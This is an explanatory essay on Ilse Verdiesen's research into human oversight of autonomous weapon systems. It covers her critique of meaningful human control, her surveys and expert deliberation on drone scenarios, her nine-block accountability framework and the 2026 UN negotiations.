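# Ilse Verdiesen on human oversight of autonomous weapon systems

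## Who is Ilse Verdiesen, and why does she think meaningful human control is not enough?

Ilse Verdiesen is an officer in the Royal Netherlands Army who studies human oversight of autonomous weapon systems. Once a human has decided to deploy these weapons, they select and engage targets that match preset criteria without further human intervention. Many lawyers and philosophers fear that they will kill people in circumstances where no human can properly be held accountable for the deaths. The standard remedy in the international debate is "meaningful human control", which requires humans to keep a significant kind of control over the use of force, though people dispute what this involves. In her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) argues that this requirement alone will not keep people accountable. She proposes adding human oversight,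 meaning supervision and review by people and institutions, most of whom never operate the weapons.

The army sent Verdiesen to Bosnia in 1996 and to Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. She holds two master's degrees, including one in systems engineering, policy analysis and management from Delft University of Technology. She wrote her doctorate there part-time over six years while holding army posts. The army supported the research and, by her account, let her conduct it independently. She was a lieutenant colonel when she defended the thesis on 3 April 2024, according to TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024). While working on her doctorate, she also joined the Dutch delegation to the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, where states discuss possible rules, and spoke on a panel at the 2023 summit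 on responsible military AI in The Hague.

She uses Value-Sensitive Design, a method in which engineers take account of human values throughout the design of a technology. It combines a conceptual investigation of which people and values the technology affects, an empirical investigation of how those people understand the values, and a technical investigation of the technology itself.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

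States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. A 2014 NATO publication that Verdiesen cites warned against defining "autonomous systems" at all, on the grounds that machines are autonomous only in particular functions, such as navigation or fuel management. The UN's disarmament research institute was also wary, noting that some definitions describe an object, such as a drone, while others describe a characteristic, such as autonomy, or a use.

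Verdiesen takes her definition of an autonomous weapon from two Dutch government advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on public international law, which published it in 2015 and kept it in a second report in 2021. They define it as a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that an attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". Verdiesen prefers this definition because it mentions the preset criteria and ties the weapon to the military targeting process, in which a human decides on deployment.

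Her main alternative was a definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who in 2022 compared twelve definitions used by states and international organisations and then wrote a value-neutral one of their own. They count an artificial agent as autonomous if it can change its internal states without the direct intervention of another agent. A robot repeating a predetermined task in a car factory is not autonomous by this definition, but both rule-based and learning systems can be. The Dutch councils' definition includes a condition that theirs leaves out, which is that no one can call the weapon back. Much of Verdiesen's case against relying on control depends on that condition.

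She also attributes only limited autonomy to these weapons. She follows Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who treat autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from someone else with respect to a particular goal. A drone that receives coordinates from its operator and picks its own route has executive autonomy, because it chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set. An agent that picked its own goals would have goal autonomy. Verdiesen holds that even a "fully" autonomous weapon has executive autonomy at most, since humans set its goals and decide whether to use it. She therefore rejects the top level of Jai Galliott's four-level scale as unrealistic with current technology. At that level, a system would create its own tasks and might imitate human moral capacities. She limits her study to weapons that could plausibly exist within fifteen years and takes the law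 of armed conflict as it stands.

If a weapon never sets its own goals, a person must have set them, but it is still unclear whether anyone can hold that person accountable for the result.

### Responsibility, accountability, control, oversight

Writers on autonomous weapons often use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, and Verdiesen thinks this has done harm. Responsibility is broader, covering both duties about the future, such as taking precautions against a foreseeable accident, and answering for what has happened. Accountability is the backward-looking part, the obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum. She takes this model from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor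 may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, audit offices and professional bodies can all serve as forums. Bovens doubts that the general public and campaign groups qualify, because they cannot impose sanctions.

A person can be accountable without being at fault. Verdiesen adopts the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's analysis, in which blame requires a capacity to act responsibly, a causal connection to the outcome and a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing. Accountability only requires an explanation, which may well be that the act was justified. A commander whose drone destroys a civilian car might have to give a court a full account and then be cleared.

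In this relationship, people need some control over events to account for them, and a forum needs some means of oversight to obtain that account. If the relationship fails and no human can properly be held to account for what a weapon did, there is an accountability gap. The UN expert group acknowledged this danger in 2018, when it included among its guiding principles that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

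### What meaningful human control asks for

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate, through reports and policy papers from 2013 onwards. (The group takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons.) The phrase spread quickly, but its meaning remained unsettled.

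In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made one of the first attempts to define meaningful human control, naming three components. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. And the weapon must be designed and tested, and the operators trained, in ways that make their control effective. All three components can be in place before the weapon is launched. Horowitz and Scharre thought the main reason to require such control was the risk of an accountability gap, in which a malfunctioning weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is responsible.

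Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more philosophical account in 2018, with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use who understands the system's capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Someone who approves strikes on a screen without understanding how the system picks them does not satisfy the tracing condition, even with a reliable radio link to the weapon. A weapon that nobody can contact after launch could, in principle, meet both conditions.

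Santoni de Sio later supervised Verdiesen's doctorate, together with Virginia Dignum, and published with Verdiesen. She therefore developed her disagreement with the literature on meaningful human control in discussion with one of its main authors.

### Her three reasons

Verdiesen's first objection is that "control" means different things in different fields. In engineering, it is a mechanism for aligning a technical system's output with its goal. In the study of organisations, it is the ability to influence what other people do, and in the study of governance, it is the way institutions regulate an activity. Delegates who all demand human control may therefore be demanding different things. This is true, but it is a reason to specify the kind of control one wants rather than abandon the word. Verdiesen keeps the word too, and uses a different one of these three senses for each layer of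 her own framework.

Her main reason, which she repeats in the formal problem statement of the thesis, is that no human can intervene once an autonomous weapon is launched. In engineering and military practice, control requires the ability to directly cause or prevent an outcome, so nobody has control over the weapon in this standard sense after launch.

The conclusion follows largely from the definition, which stipulates that an autonomous weapon's attack cannot be stopped. A drone with a working data link and an abort command falls outside that definition, and so outside the argument, although its makers and its critics might both call it autonomous. The reasoning also shifts slightly, because the Dutch councils wrote about an *attack* that cannot be stopped after launch, whereas Verdiesen writes of a *weapon* that is beyond reach after launch. The launch of the weapon and the start of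 the attack nearly coincide for a missile, but not for the drone in her own running example. That drone circles over soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It carries air-to-ground missiles and image-recognition software, and has several preprogrammed ways to engage a threat. It then detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. Nothing in the scenario rules out a radio order to hold fire at that point.

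The argument also seems to apply to too many weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet the gunner controls it in the ordinary sense by deciding where and when to fire. An autonomous weapon differs because the person who launches it does not know exactly what it will hit. This lack of foresight would be a better basis for Verdiesen's worry than the lack of a recall button. It would also cover weapons with an abort command, since an operator with three seconds to judge an unfamiliar situation may be little better off than one with no link to the weapon.

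The main theories of meaningful human control do not depend on live intervention. Horowitz and Scharre call for informed decisions, testing and training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for a system that responds to the right reasons and a human who understands that system. An objection to control as the power to interrupt therefore does little to weaken either account.

Her remaining complaint is that the literature offers no consistent, usable concept of meaningful human control. She cites Elke Schwarz on how hard it is to quantify the necessary level of control, but she acknowledges that several scholars have since made progress towards a practical concept. Amoroso and Tamburrini connect ethical principles to weapon use through "if-then" rules. Steven Umbrello distinguishes two levels of abstraction, at which different agents have different degrees of control over the decision to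 deploy. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the tracking and tracing conditions into properties that designers can build for, covering how humans and artificial agents interact. Verdiesen notes that they also concede that meaningful human control is "necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI".

Her description is fair, but the use she makes of it is more open to question. The three proposals approach the task differently, which supports the charge of inconsistency, but each was written to be used, which weakens the charge that nothing is usable. Umbrello's account in particular already spreads control over several agents. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues were writing about ethical AI in general, where alignment with society's values and norms requires a larger set of design objectives. Verdiesen needs the claim that meaningful human control fails to secure accountability for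 weapons, which they did not make.

If vagueness disqualifies meaningful human control, it should also disqualify Verdiesen's alternative, human oversight, unless her framework makes oversight more precise. By her own account, scholars have studied oversight less than control, and nobody had offered a framework for it before hers. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic found in 2012 that existing oversight mechanisms were ineffective, and John Williams warned in 2015 that oversight might erode until it became meaningless.

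### What control leaves out

Verdiesen's point about institutions answers all this better than any of the three reasons. She observes that Horowitz and Scharre mostly treat control as a relation between one operator or commander and one device. She says the same of Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who in 2016 extended meaningful human control to the periods before, during and after hostilities. That is a little harsh on Roff and Moyes, who explicitly linked control to systems of accountability for cases in which earlier safeguards fail. But her general point holds, even against the tracing condition. Suppose an investigator can trace a wrongful strike to a commander who understood the weapon and knew that she was responsible. That satisfies the tracing condition, but whether she ever has to explain herself depends on whether records exist, whether a court or parliament has the power to demand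 them, and whether anyone in that body can read them. If accountability is a relationship with a forum, no account of the commander and the machine alone can guarantee it.

This gives her a reason to supplement meaningful human control but not to drop it, and her thesis is mostly consistent with that. She calls oversight an alternative view "complementary to Meaningful Human Control" that provides additional opportunities to secure accountability. Her wording is sometimes inconsistent, though. One page earlier, she offers "an additional perspective" that focuses on oversight "instead of" meaningful human control.

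Verdiesen's claim in 2019 was much stronger than her claim in 2024, and her support for it was weaker. In 2017 she had titled an essay "How do we ensure that we remain in control of our autonomous weapons?" Two years later, in the conference abstract *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2019) concluded that control "in strict sense is not possible". She derived this from AI's autonomy, interactivity and adaptability, three characteristics taken from work by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. Interactivity, as they define it, means that an agent and its environment can act upon each other, which is a precondition for controlling anything. Autonomy in their sense means only that the agent can change state without a direct prompt. A robot vacuum cleaner does that, and its owner can still switch it off. Adaptability is a more serious problem, because a system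 that rewrites its own rules becomes harder to predict, but that doesn't make it impossible to control. By 2024 she had based her argument on the moment of launch instead of the nature of AI, and had begun to speak of a complement to control.

It also fits the language that governments use. HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), from a think tank in The Hague, sets several official texts side by side. The UN expert group's agreed principles refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". The call to action from the summit series on responsible military AI speaks of ensuring human oversight of the use of AI systems, and a US-led political declaration says senior officials should oversee them effectively and appropriately. Diplomats had therefore already included oversight, though mostly without saying who must oversee what.

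### The negotiations in late 2026

The UN expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report by consensus. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful". According to an automatic transcript from the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said that the final report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. In the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Russia insisted that each state should decide on the forms of control. Türkiye had already said, according to another United Nations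 transcript, that it understood the agreed text not to require constant direct human control. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group meets, took up the report in November. ICRC (2026), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, regretted that the conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 supporters of such rules. States settled for further talks, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The official Dutch contribution was largely procedural. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*,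 the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament stressed that the group's first three-year mandate allowed it to concentrate its efforts. As chairman, In den Bosch had to find wording that every delegation could accept, so his work in that role is little indication of how much human control his own government would insist on. TU Delft reported that, when Verdiesen took her degree, the Dutch Ministry of Defence said it wants clear international agreements on military AI.

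## What do soldiers, civilians and experts value when weapons act on their own?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons say that letting machines make life-and-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". When Verdiesen began studying the subject in 2016, she found almost no research on where soldiers or the public would draw that line. She spent five months at the MIT Media Lab researching this question and reported the results in her master's thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017).

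To decide which values to measure, Verdiesen surveyed 57 people online and interviewed six experts, including Michael Horowitz, two Dutch officers and the anti-"killer robot" campaigner Peter Asaro. When the online respondents could name any value they liked, their most common answers were accountability and effectiveness. The experts' answers included human dignity, the ability to intervene at all times and the ability to recall the weapons. She settled on nine ratings: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety.

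That list omits accountability and control, the two subjects of Verdiesen's later work. Blame comes closest to accountability, but she later wrote that a person can be accountable without being at fault. She admits that she had no objective method for choosing the values and that other researchers would probably have chosen differently. She and her co-authors later conceded that anxiety is an emotion and not a moral value. Support and expectations are arguably not moral values either, so the survey measured people's attitudes to a drone strike at least as much as their values.

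### A drone strike near Mosul

Everyone who took the survey read about a military convoy bringing supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, with an armed drone overhead. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed with four people and large weapon-shaped objects inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

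Verdiesen randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a drone scenario. The drone had a human operator in one version and was autonomous in the other two. In one of the autonomous versions, it also "independently deliberates between a series of options" and weighs the pros and cons before it attacks. Respondents then rated statements such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

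For her thesis, Verdiesen emailed the survey to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on. In June 2017 she collected 239 usable responses from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 from soldiers and 90 from civilian staff. All but 12 respondents were men. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) added 294 civilians from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks whose workers mostly live in the United States. The average ratings for four of the statements follow, with a range where the two autonomous versions differed.

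| Statement | Defence staff, human-operated | Defence staff, autonomous | Online civilians, human-operated | Online civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | about 30 | about 30 |
| It can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | about 42 | about 42 |
| It is to blame for the action | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

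Both groups were more anxious about the autonomous drones and supported them less. The defence staff also had less trust and confidence in them and thought they showed less respect for human dignity. All these differences among the defence staff were significant at the 5% level. Their ratings for fairness and expectations barely differed between versions. Neither the thesis nor the article gives effect sizes, and the article reports the civilians' averages without testing the differences for significance.

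Verdiesen and colleagues write in their abstract that both groups saw autonomous weapons as less respectful of human dignity. Their civilian data don't support this, since civilians gave all three drones nearly the same low rating. In the discussion they say only that the effect was "less apparent" among civilians. The common ground they hoped to offer the ethical debate is therefore limited to anxiety about autonomous weapons and lower support for them.

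The samples can't show that soldiers care more about dignity than civilians do. More than a third of the defence sample were civilians themselves, and the two samples also differed in nationality and in how they were recruited. Neither was representative of its population. Nothing prevented a member of the defence ministry from answering twice or forwarding the link to someone outside it. In addition, 32 more people completed the plain autonomous version of the survey than the human-operated one. Verdiesen suspected that either the software was faulty or people who had expected a survey about autonomous weapons quit when they got an ordinary drone. If people did quit for that reason, the groups completing each version were no longer properly random.

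The final survey is also limited because it used only a scenario in which the strike killed children. Verdiesen chose this outcome because it had shown the differences between drones most clearly in a pilot survey of 510 people on Mechanical Turk. In that pilot, support depended far more on whether the strike killed bystanders than on whether a human operated the drone. Her results therefore reveal little about how people would judge an autonomous weapon that hit only its target.

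### Does a weapon have a mind?

The thesis was mainly about agency perception, or how far people see a machine as able to think and plan. Before collecting the final data, Verdiesen registered the hypothesis that soldiers regard an autonomous weapon as a tool like any other, and so would attribute no more agency to a plain autonomous drone than to a human-operated one. The defence staff attributed significantly more agency to the plain autonomous drone (p = .001). They attributed more still to an autonomous drone that deliberated, though the difference between the two autonomous versions was not quite significant (p = .063). The online respondents in the pilot also saw more agency in autonomous drones. Verdiesen rejected her hypothesis and concluded that people see these weapons as more than tools.

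The agency scores may not mean that much. Verdiesen measured agency by averaging agreement with four statements, such as that the drone "thinks independently about what to do about the vehicle" or "decides independently" whether to eliminate it. Those statements are plainly false of a drone with a human at the controls. Someone could agree with them about an autonomous drone simply because it attacks without human approval, and still think of it as a machine following a program. Verdiesen dropped a fifth statement, about consulting moral rules, from an early version of the scale because the answers to it did not fit with the other four. Respondents apparently distinguished between planning an attack and judging whether it is right.

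Soldiers and their civilian colleagues at the ministry agreed closely on how much agency the human-operated drone and the plain autonomous one had. But soldiers saw much more agency than the civilians did in the drone that deliberated. Verdiesen could not explain this difference, but speculated that soldiers may have taken the description more literally, or that the civilians' greater experience of working with AI may have played a role.

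The blame ratings are more relevant to accountability, and the two samples differ most on them. The online civilians blamed the autonomous drones about 20 points more than the human-operated one. The defence staff blamed every drone very little, and the autonomous ones least. This fits the idea of a weapon as a tool better than their agency scores do. They may have counted the pilot as part of "the drone" in the human-operated version, but the final survey had no separate question about the humans involved.

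In Verdiesen's first pilot study, the more agency respondents saw in the drone, the more they blamed it and the less they blamed its commander, though both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.24). If this pattern is real, describing a weapon as a thinking machine could help a commander escape blame, and people could perceive an accountability gap even where the law is clear. But a similar shift between drone and commander, which Verdiesen found when she asked who had caused the harm, did not reappear in a second pilot with 709 people. She then dropped the questions about the commander, saying they needed more study.

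To reach more people, Verdiesen proposed a "Moral Machine for Autonomous Weapons", a proposal she also published with Dignum and Iyad Rahwan in 2018. It would be modelled on the MIT website where millions of people had judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. Users would see pairs of strikes that differ in one respect, such as the type of weapon, the location or the number of bystanders. Verdiesen wanted the site to be password-protected at first and never to let users design scenarios, in case they used it to target groups such as Muslims or women.

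### Ethics by participation

In *Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation*, Verdiesen, Dignum and Van den Hoven (2018) tried to find out what people think after discussing an issue, rather than the opinions they may have formed in seconds when answering a survey. They wanted to help people reason ethically through a structured discussion, and called this "ethics by participation". Other researchers were working on machines that reason ethically, either by learning norms from examples or by following programmed rules.

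They distinguish social acceptance, the fact that people accept something, from moral acceptability, a judgement about whether they should. For example, residents of a polluted city centre might vote to ban old diesel cars, while shopkeepers who would lose income vote against it. The vote would show which side is larger, but not whether the ban shares the costs and benefits fairly.

Their online platform, Massive Open Online Deliberation, measures social acceptance. A user proposes a question and has four weeks to attract enough support for a debate. Participants suggest answers and argue for and against them, backing each argument with a link to a source. They then rank the five most popular answers, and the software combines the rankings by comparing the answers in pairs.

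The platform offered two methods for assessing moral acceptability. One was a questionnaire adapted from psychology, with seven questions about harm, fairness and authority, such as whether an option would deny someone their rights. The software averaged the answers. The other method was a discussion in which participants named the values that each option promoted or threatened, explained what they meant by those values, and ranked the options again.

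The questionnaire doesn't really solve the problem it was designed to solve. Averaging participants' beliefs about harm and fairness still only measures their opinions, and a majority can be wrong about fairness just as it can be wrong about a ban. The questionnaire also covers whether an option shows a lack of respect for authority, although some of the best causes in history have shown the same disrespect. The team had reworded the questions because test users found them confusing, but had not checked whether the new wording measured the same thing.

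The main trial took place at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam in July 2017, where 616 people discussed 65 issues in areas such as education and radicalisation. None of the issues concerned weapons. The groups talked partly face to face and used the value discussion, so the trial did not test the questionnaire. Half of the participants changed their ranking after the discussion, and the group's first choice changed on 15 issues. Of the 303 people who filled in an exit questionnaire, most said they understood the others better, including about 60% of those whose ranking had stayed the same. The results are decent evidence that people found the discussions useful, but weaker evidence that the discussions changed their minds, since some people will rank four options differently the second time even without a discussion.

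### Twelve experts and a rock by the road

Klara Pigmans, who had analysed the Rotterdam results, developed the method further in her Delft dissertation, *Value deliberation* (2020). In her Value Deliberation Process, participants rank a set of options, discuss the values at stake, and rank the options again. Verdiesen and Dignum used this process in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (2023) to study what experts think about autonomous weapons.

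The experts considered Verdiesen's road-clearing scenario at the point where the drone has detected movement behind the rock. They ranked six options from most to least acceptable.

| Option | What the drone recognises | What it does | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and does nothing more | 1 | 1 |
| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
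| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Three armed members of an opposing group, with 99% confidence from facial recognition | Attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| E | The same three people, with the same confidence | Informs the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| F | – | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, and 14 of them took part in two online sessions. Two did parts of the questionnaire at the wrong time, which left 12 usable results. The participants came from the defence ministry, research, policy, industry and an NGO, and about a fifth were soldiers.

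The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking and adds them up. In their version, the lowest total wins. If first place counts as one point and last place as six, totals can range from 12, when all 12 people put an option first, to 72, when they all put it last.

The order was A, B, E, C, D, F before the discussion, and C and D swapped places after it. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes which options people see as acceptable. In her dissertation, Verdiesen adds that the change is sometimes unconscious, because most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. She suggests that the method could also help with decisions about municipal parks or nitrogen policy.

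One swap between neighbouring options isn't enough to support that conclusion. A participant who reverses C and D changes the gap between them by only two points, so if the totals were close, one or two people could have caused the swap. They might have changed their rankings because of the discussion, or because they read two very similar options more carefully the second time. Many participants didn't notice any change, which fits more careful reading at least as well as an unconscious shift in values. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that ranked the options twice without discussing them. One participant did this, finishing the questionnaire before the discussion began, but the researchers excluded that result.

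Verdiesen defends her sample size with "information power", the idea that a qualitative study needs fewer participants when each has more relevant information. Her question was narrow, she used a single scenario, her participants knew the subject well, and she judged the dialogue to be of high quality. She decided against extra sessions with laypeople because she thought they would add no useful qualitative data. Instead, she asked four outside experts to review the results, and the two who replied said they could use the results in their work.

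This is a reasonable defence of the study as a way of collecting arguments, since twelve well-chosen experts can easily raise most of the considerations that matter. But the claim that discussion changes people's rankings is causal, and testing it requires a comparison group, however expert the participants are. Two outsiders finding the results useful doesn't support the claim either, because useful results can still be wrong.

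One participant in the study, an expert in computer vision, thought that 99% confidence was too uncertain and that adding the figure did not improve the system because it made the system harder to understand. The soldiers, who were not computer vision experts, thought adding the figure made the system more reliable. They also judged the scenario by their rules of engagement and by whether the people behind the rock showed hostile intent. Another participant was uncomfortable with the image recognition and raised concerns about privacy.

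Both readings of the number are understandable. 99% sounds like near certainty to a soldier used to deciding on a glimpse through binoculars. Someone who builds such systems knows that a confidence score is only the software's estimate, which can be badly wrong when the light or the angle differs from the training images. After the discussion, the group as a whole reversed the order of two options and rated automatic attack with facial recognition above automatic attack without it. That is closer to the soldiers' view, but the change is too small to show that they persuaded anyone. The disagreement matters more to a designer than the ranking, because a commander and an engineer could approve the same 99% threshold while understanding it quite differently.

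The experts also chose relevant values from a list of 16, favouring safety, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability, explainability and meaningful human control. Human dignity was on the list but not among their main choices, although it had been one of the main findings of the earlier surveys. Some participants mentioned the dehumanisation of the target as a disadvantage. No children die in the road-clearing scenario, and its targets are aiming at soldiers, so the experts may have been thinking about a different kind of case.

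Participants most clearly preferred that a human decide whether to fire. Options A, B and E ranked highest both times, even though participants worried about responding too late to the threat. Option F's ranking is hard to interpret, because anyone who accepted even a simple warning had reason to put it last. In *When AI goes to war*, Perez Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov found a similar preference among young people who discussed autonomous weapons in "youth juries". The jurors wanted to keep humans in the decision-making process and believed that only humans are capable of moral agency.

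The experts most liked the drones that only warn or that wait for permission. These drones fall outside Verdiesen's definition of an autonomous weapon because they do not attack without further human intervention. They leave humans in direct control of the decision to fire, and Verdiesen says such control is impossible once an autonomous weapon is launched. Her framework has to work for the automatic attacks in C and D, which the experts liked much less.

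## Where does her framework find gaps in human oversight?

Verdiesen's framework has to address the attacks her experts liked least, those in which a drone fires without human approval. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) divides the control of a weapon into nine blocks and looks for empty ones. The article appeared online in August 2020 and in the journal's 2021 volume.

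Verdiesen's framework starts from Bovens's view of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among others. Orders, laws and regulations also direct what people do, but they don't in themselves require anyone to explain their conduct to a forum. An army can therefore control its weapons closely and still not be accountable for them.

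### Three accountability gaps

Verdiesen and her co-authors describe three accountability gaps. In a technical gap, the system's design prevents people from retrieving information about its decisions, so the operator can't give a meaningful account of them. In a socio-technical gap, an expert could interpret the system's behaviour, but the operator lacks the skill or motivation to do so. In a governance gap, the operator could explain what happened, but no institution presses operators, commanders or engineers to explain themselves.

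Suppose the drone in Verdiesen's road-clearing scenario fires at the people behind the rock, who turn out to be farmers. If the drone kept no record of why it classified them as armed, the gap is technical. If it kept a record that the commander can't read, the gap is socio-technical. If the commander can read the record but nobody asks her about the strike, the gap is one of governance.

Motivation matters because machines can make people feel less responsible. Verdiesen and colleagues cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warned in 2006 that users of computer decision aids may come to feel that the machine is in charge, which creates a "moral buffer" between them and the decision.

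### The nine blocks

The team adapted the grid's three layers from Van den Berg's model of cyberspace. Technology forms the inner layer, people interact with it in the middle layer, and institutions in the outer layer govern those people's activities. Each layer uses one of the three senses of control that Verdiesen distinguishes.

The technical layer relies on feedback, as a thermostat does. For the socio-technical layer, the team follows Madalina Busuioc, who distinguishes kinds of control by their timing. Control in advance sets the limits of an agent's freedom. Ongoing control specifies the agent's goals but not its actions. Control afterwards, or accountability, establishes whether the agent stayed within its mandate.

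For the governance layer, the team draws on Udo Pesch, who found that institutional control is weak in engineering because engineers have no clearly defined forum to answer to. Engineers rely instead on codes of conduct and methods such as Value-Sensitive Design.

The table shows what happens in each block, followed by the instrument that the team found in use in the Netherlands.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
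|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Advance supervision: mission mandate | 2. Oversight of use: targeting process | 3. Review: post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | 4. Advance control: rules of engagement | 5. Ongoing control: forward air control | 6. Accounting for use: after-action report |
| Technical | 7. Input: weapon control status | 8. Feedback: guided or fire-and-forget munitions | 9. Output: battle damage assessment |

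Before deployment, institutions must settle who will account to whom (block 1). Operators must understand what the system can and can't do and set suitable restrictions (block 4). The system must be able to take in those restrictions, such as the boundary of its area of operation (block 7). During deployment, an institution should oversee the system's use (block 2), and operators should understand its behaviour well enough to supervise it (block 5). The system should keep checking its output against its goals (block 8). Afterwards, people must be able to verify and understand what the system did (block 9), and its operators must be able to account for it (block 6). A forum must have the power to demand that account and impose sanctions if it is unsatisfactory (block 3).

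A failure in one block can spread to others. If a drone can't accept the boundary of its area as input, it can't check whether it has stayed inside, and investigators may struggle to establish this later. That leaves the operator with little to report and parliament with little to review. Poor supervision in advance can affect every other block.

The team reviewed the academic literature and found no process that would fill block 2. In her thesis, Verdiesen writes more cautiously that such a mechanism "seems to be lacking".

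### How Dutch forces fill the grid

Before a mission, the UN or NATO issues a mandate that sets out the troops' tasks but gives no details about weapons. Commanders base the rules of engagement on this mandate. These rules determine the options for weapon control status, which sets the level of control over a weapon. During the mission, a forward air controller can exercise different levels of control over a weapon's release. Some weapons, such as guided missiles, have a feedback loop after launch, but most are "fire-and-forget" and have none.

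After an attack, the military assesses the damage, including any collateral damage, and uses the results in an after-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. After the mission, the government evaluates it for parliament and publishes the evaluation, which mentions the rules of engagement and how often troops used their weapons. The government sometimes orders another review five years later, but not routinely.

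Lessons from after-action reports can lead the armed forces to change their own rules of engagement, but post-mission reviews seldom influence the next mandate. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that this is because the reviews are national, while the UN or NATO writes the mandate, and it is hard to get one country's perspective into a multilateral text.

Two Dutch instruments that belong in block 1 are missing from the grid. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the report by the Dutch advisory councils AIV and CAVV from which Verdiesen takes her definition, describes a committee that advises the defence minister on whether new weapons are lawful. The committee helps the Netherlands carry out Article 36 reviews, the legal reviews of new weapons required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Its members come from the armed forces and the defence ministry, so it isn't independent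 either.

The other missing instrument is the "Article 100 letter", in which the Dutch government informs parliament that it is deploying the armed forces. In their second report, published in English as AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the councils call for the government to pay more attention to autonomous weapons in these letters. Parliament could then ask about a weapon before its first use, even though the UN or NATO mandate contains nothing about it.

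### What changes when the weapon is autonomous

Much of the grid still works for an autonomous weapon. Humans choose the target criteria beforehand, within the rules of engagement and the mandate, and they can assess the damage, report on the attack and review the mission afterwards. The gaps arise during deployment. Block 5 is empty because the weapon runs its own feedback loop, as a heat-seeking missile does, and nobody has ongoing control of the specific actions it takes to reach its goal. Block 2 is empty because no independent institution oversees the weapon's use. Some less autonomous weapons may accept orders after launch, but the team leaves open how well anyone could supervise such fast and complex systems.

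Dutch forces govern the use of force during a mission through a targeting process with six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing targets, analysing capabilities, deciding on and assigning forces, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Verdiesen and colleagues place this process in block 2 for conventional weapons, but they don't think it closes the gap, because the military runs it and no independent institution monitors it. Soldiers who break the law answer to a military court only afterwards.

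The gap in block 5 doesn't quite fit the definition of ongoing control that the team borrowed from Busuioc. Her definition covers an agent's goals and leaves specific actions to the agent, so a lack of control over those actions is not a failure of ongoing control. But people do lose the chance to change an unreachable weapon's goals after launch. If villagers arrived on the road that the soldiers were clearing, the commander could not give the drone stricter criteria.

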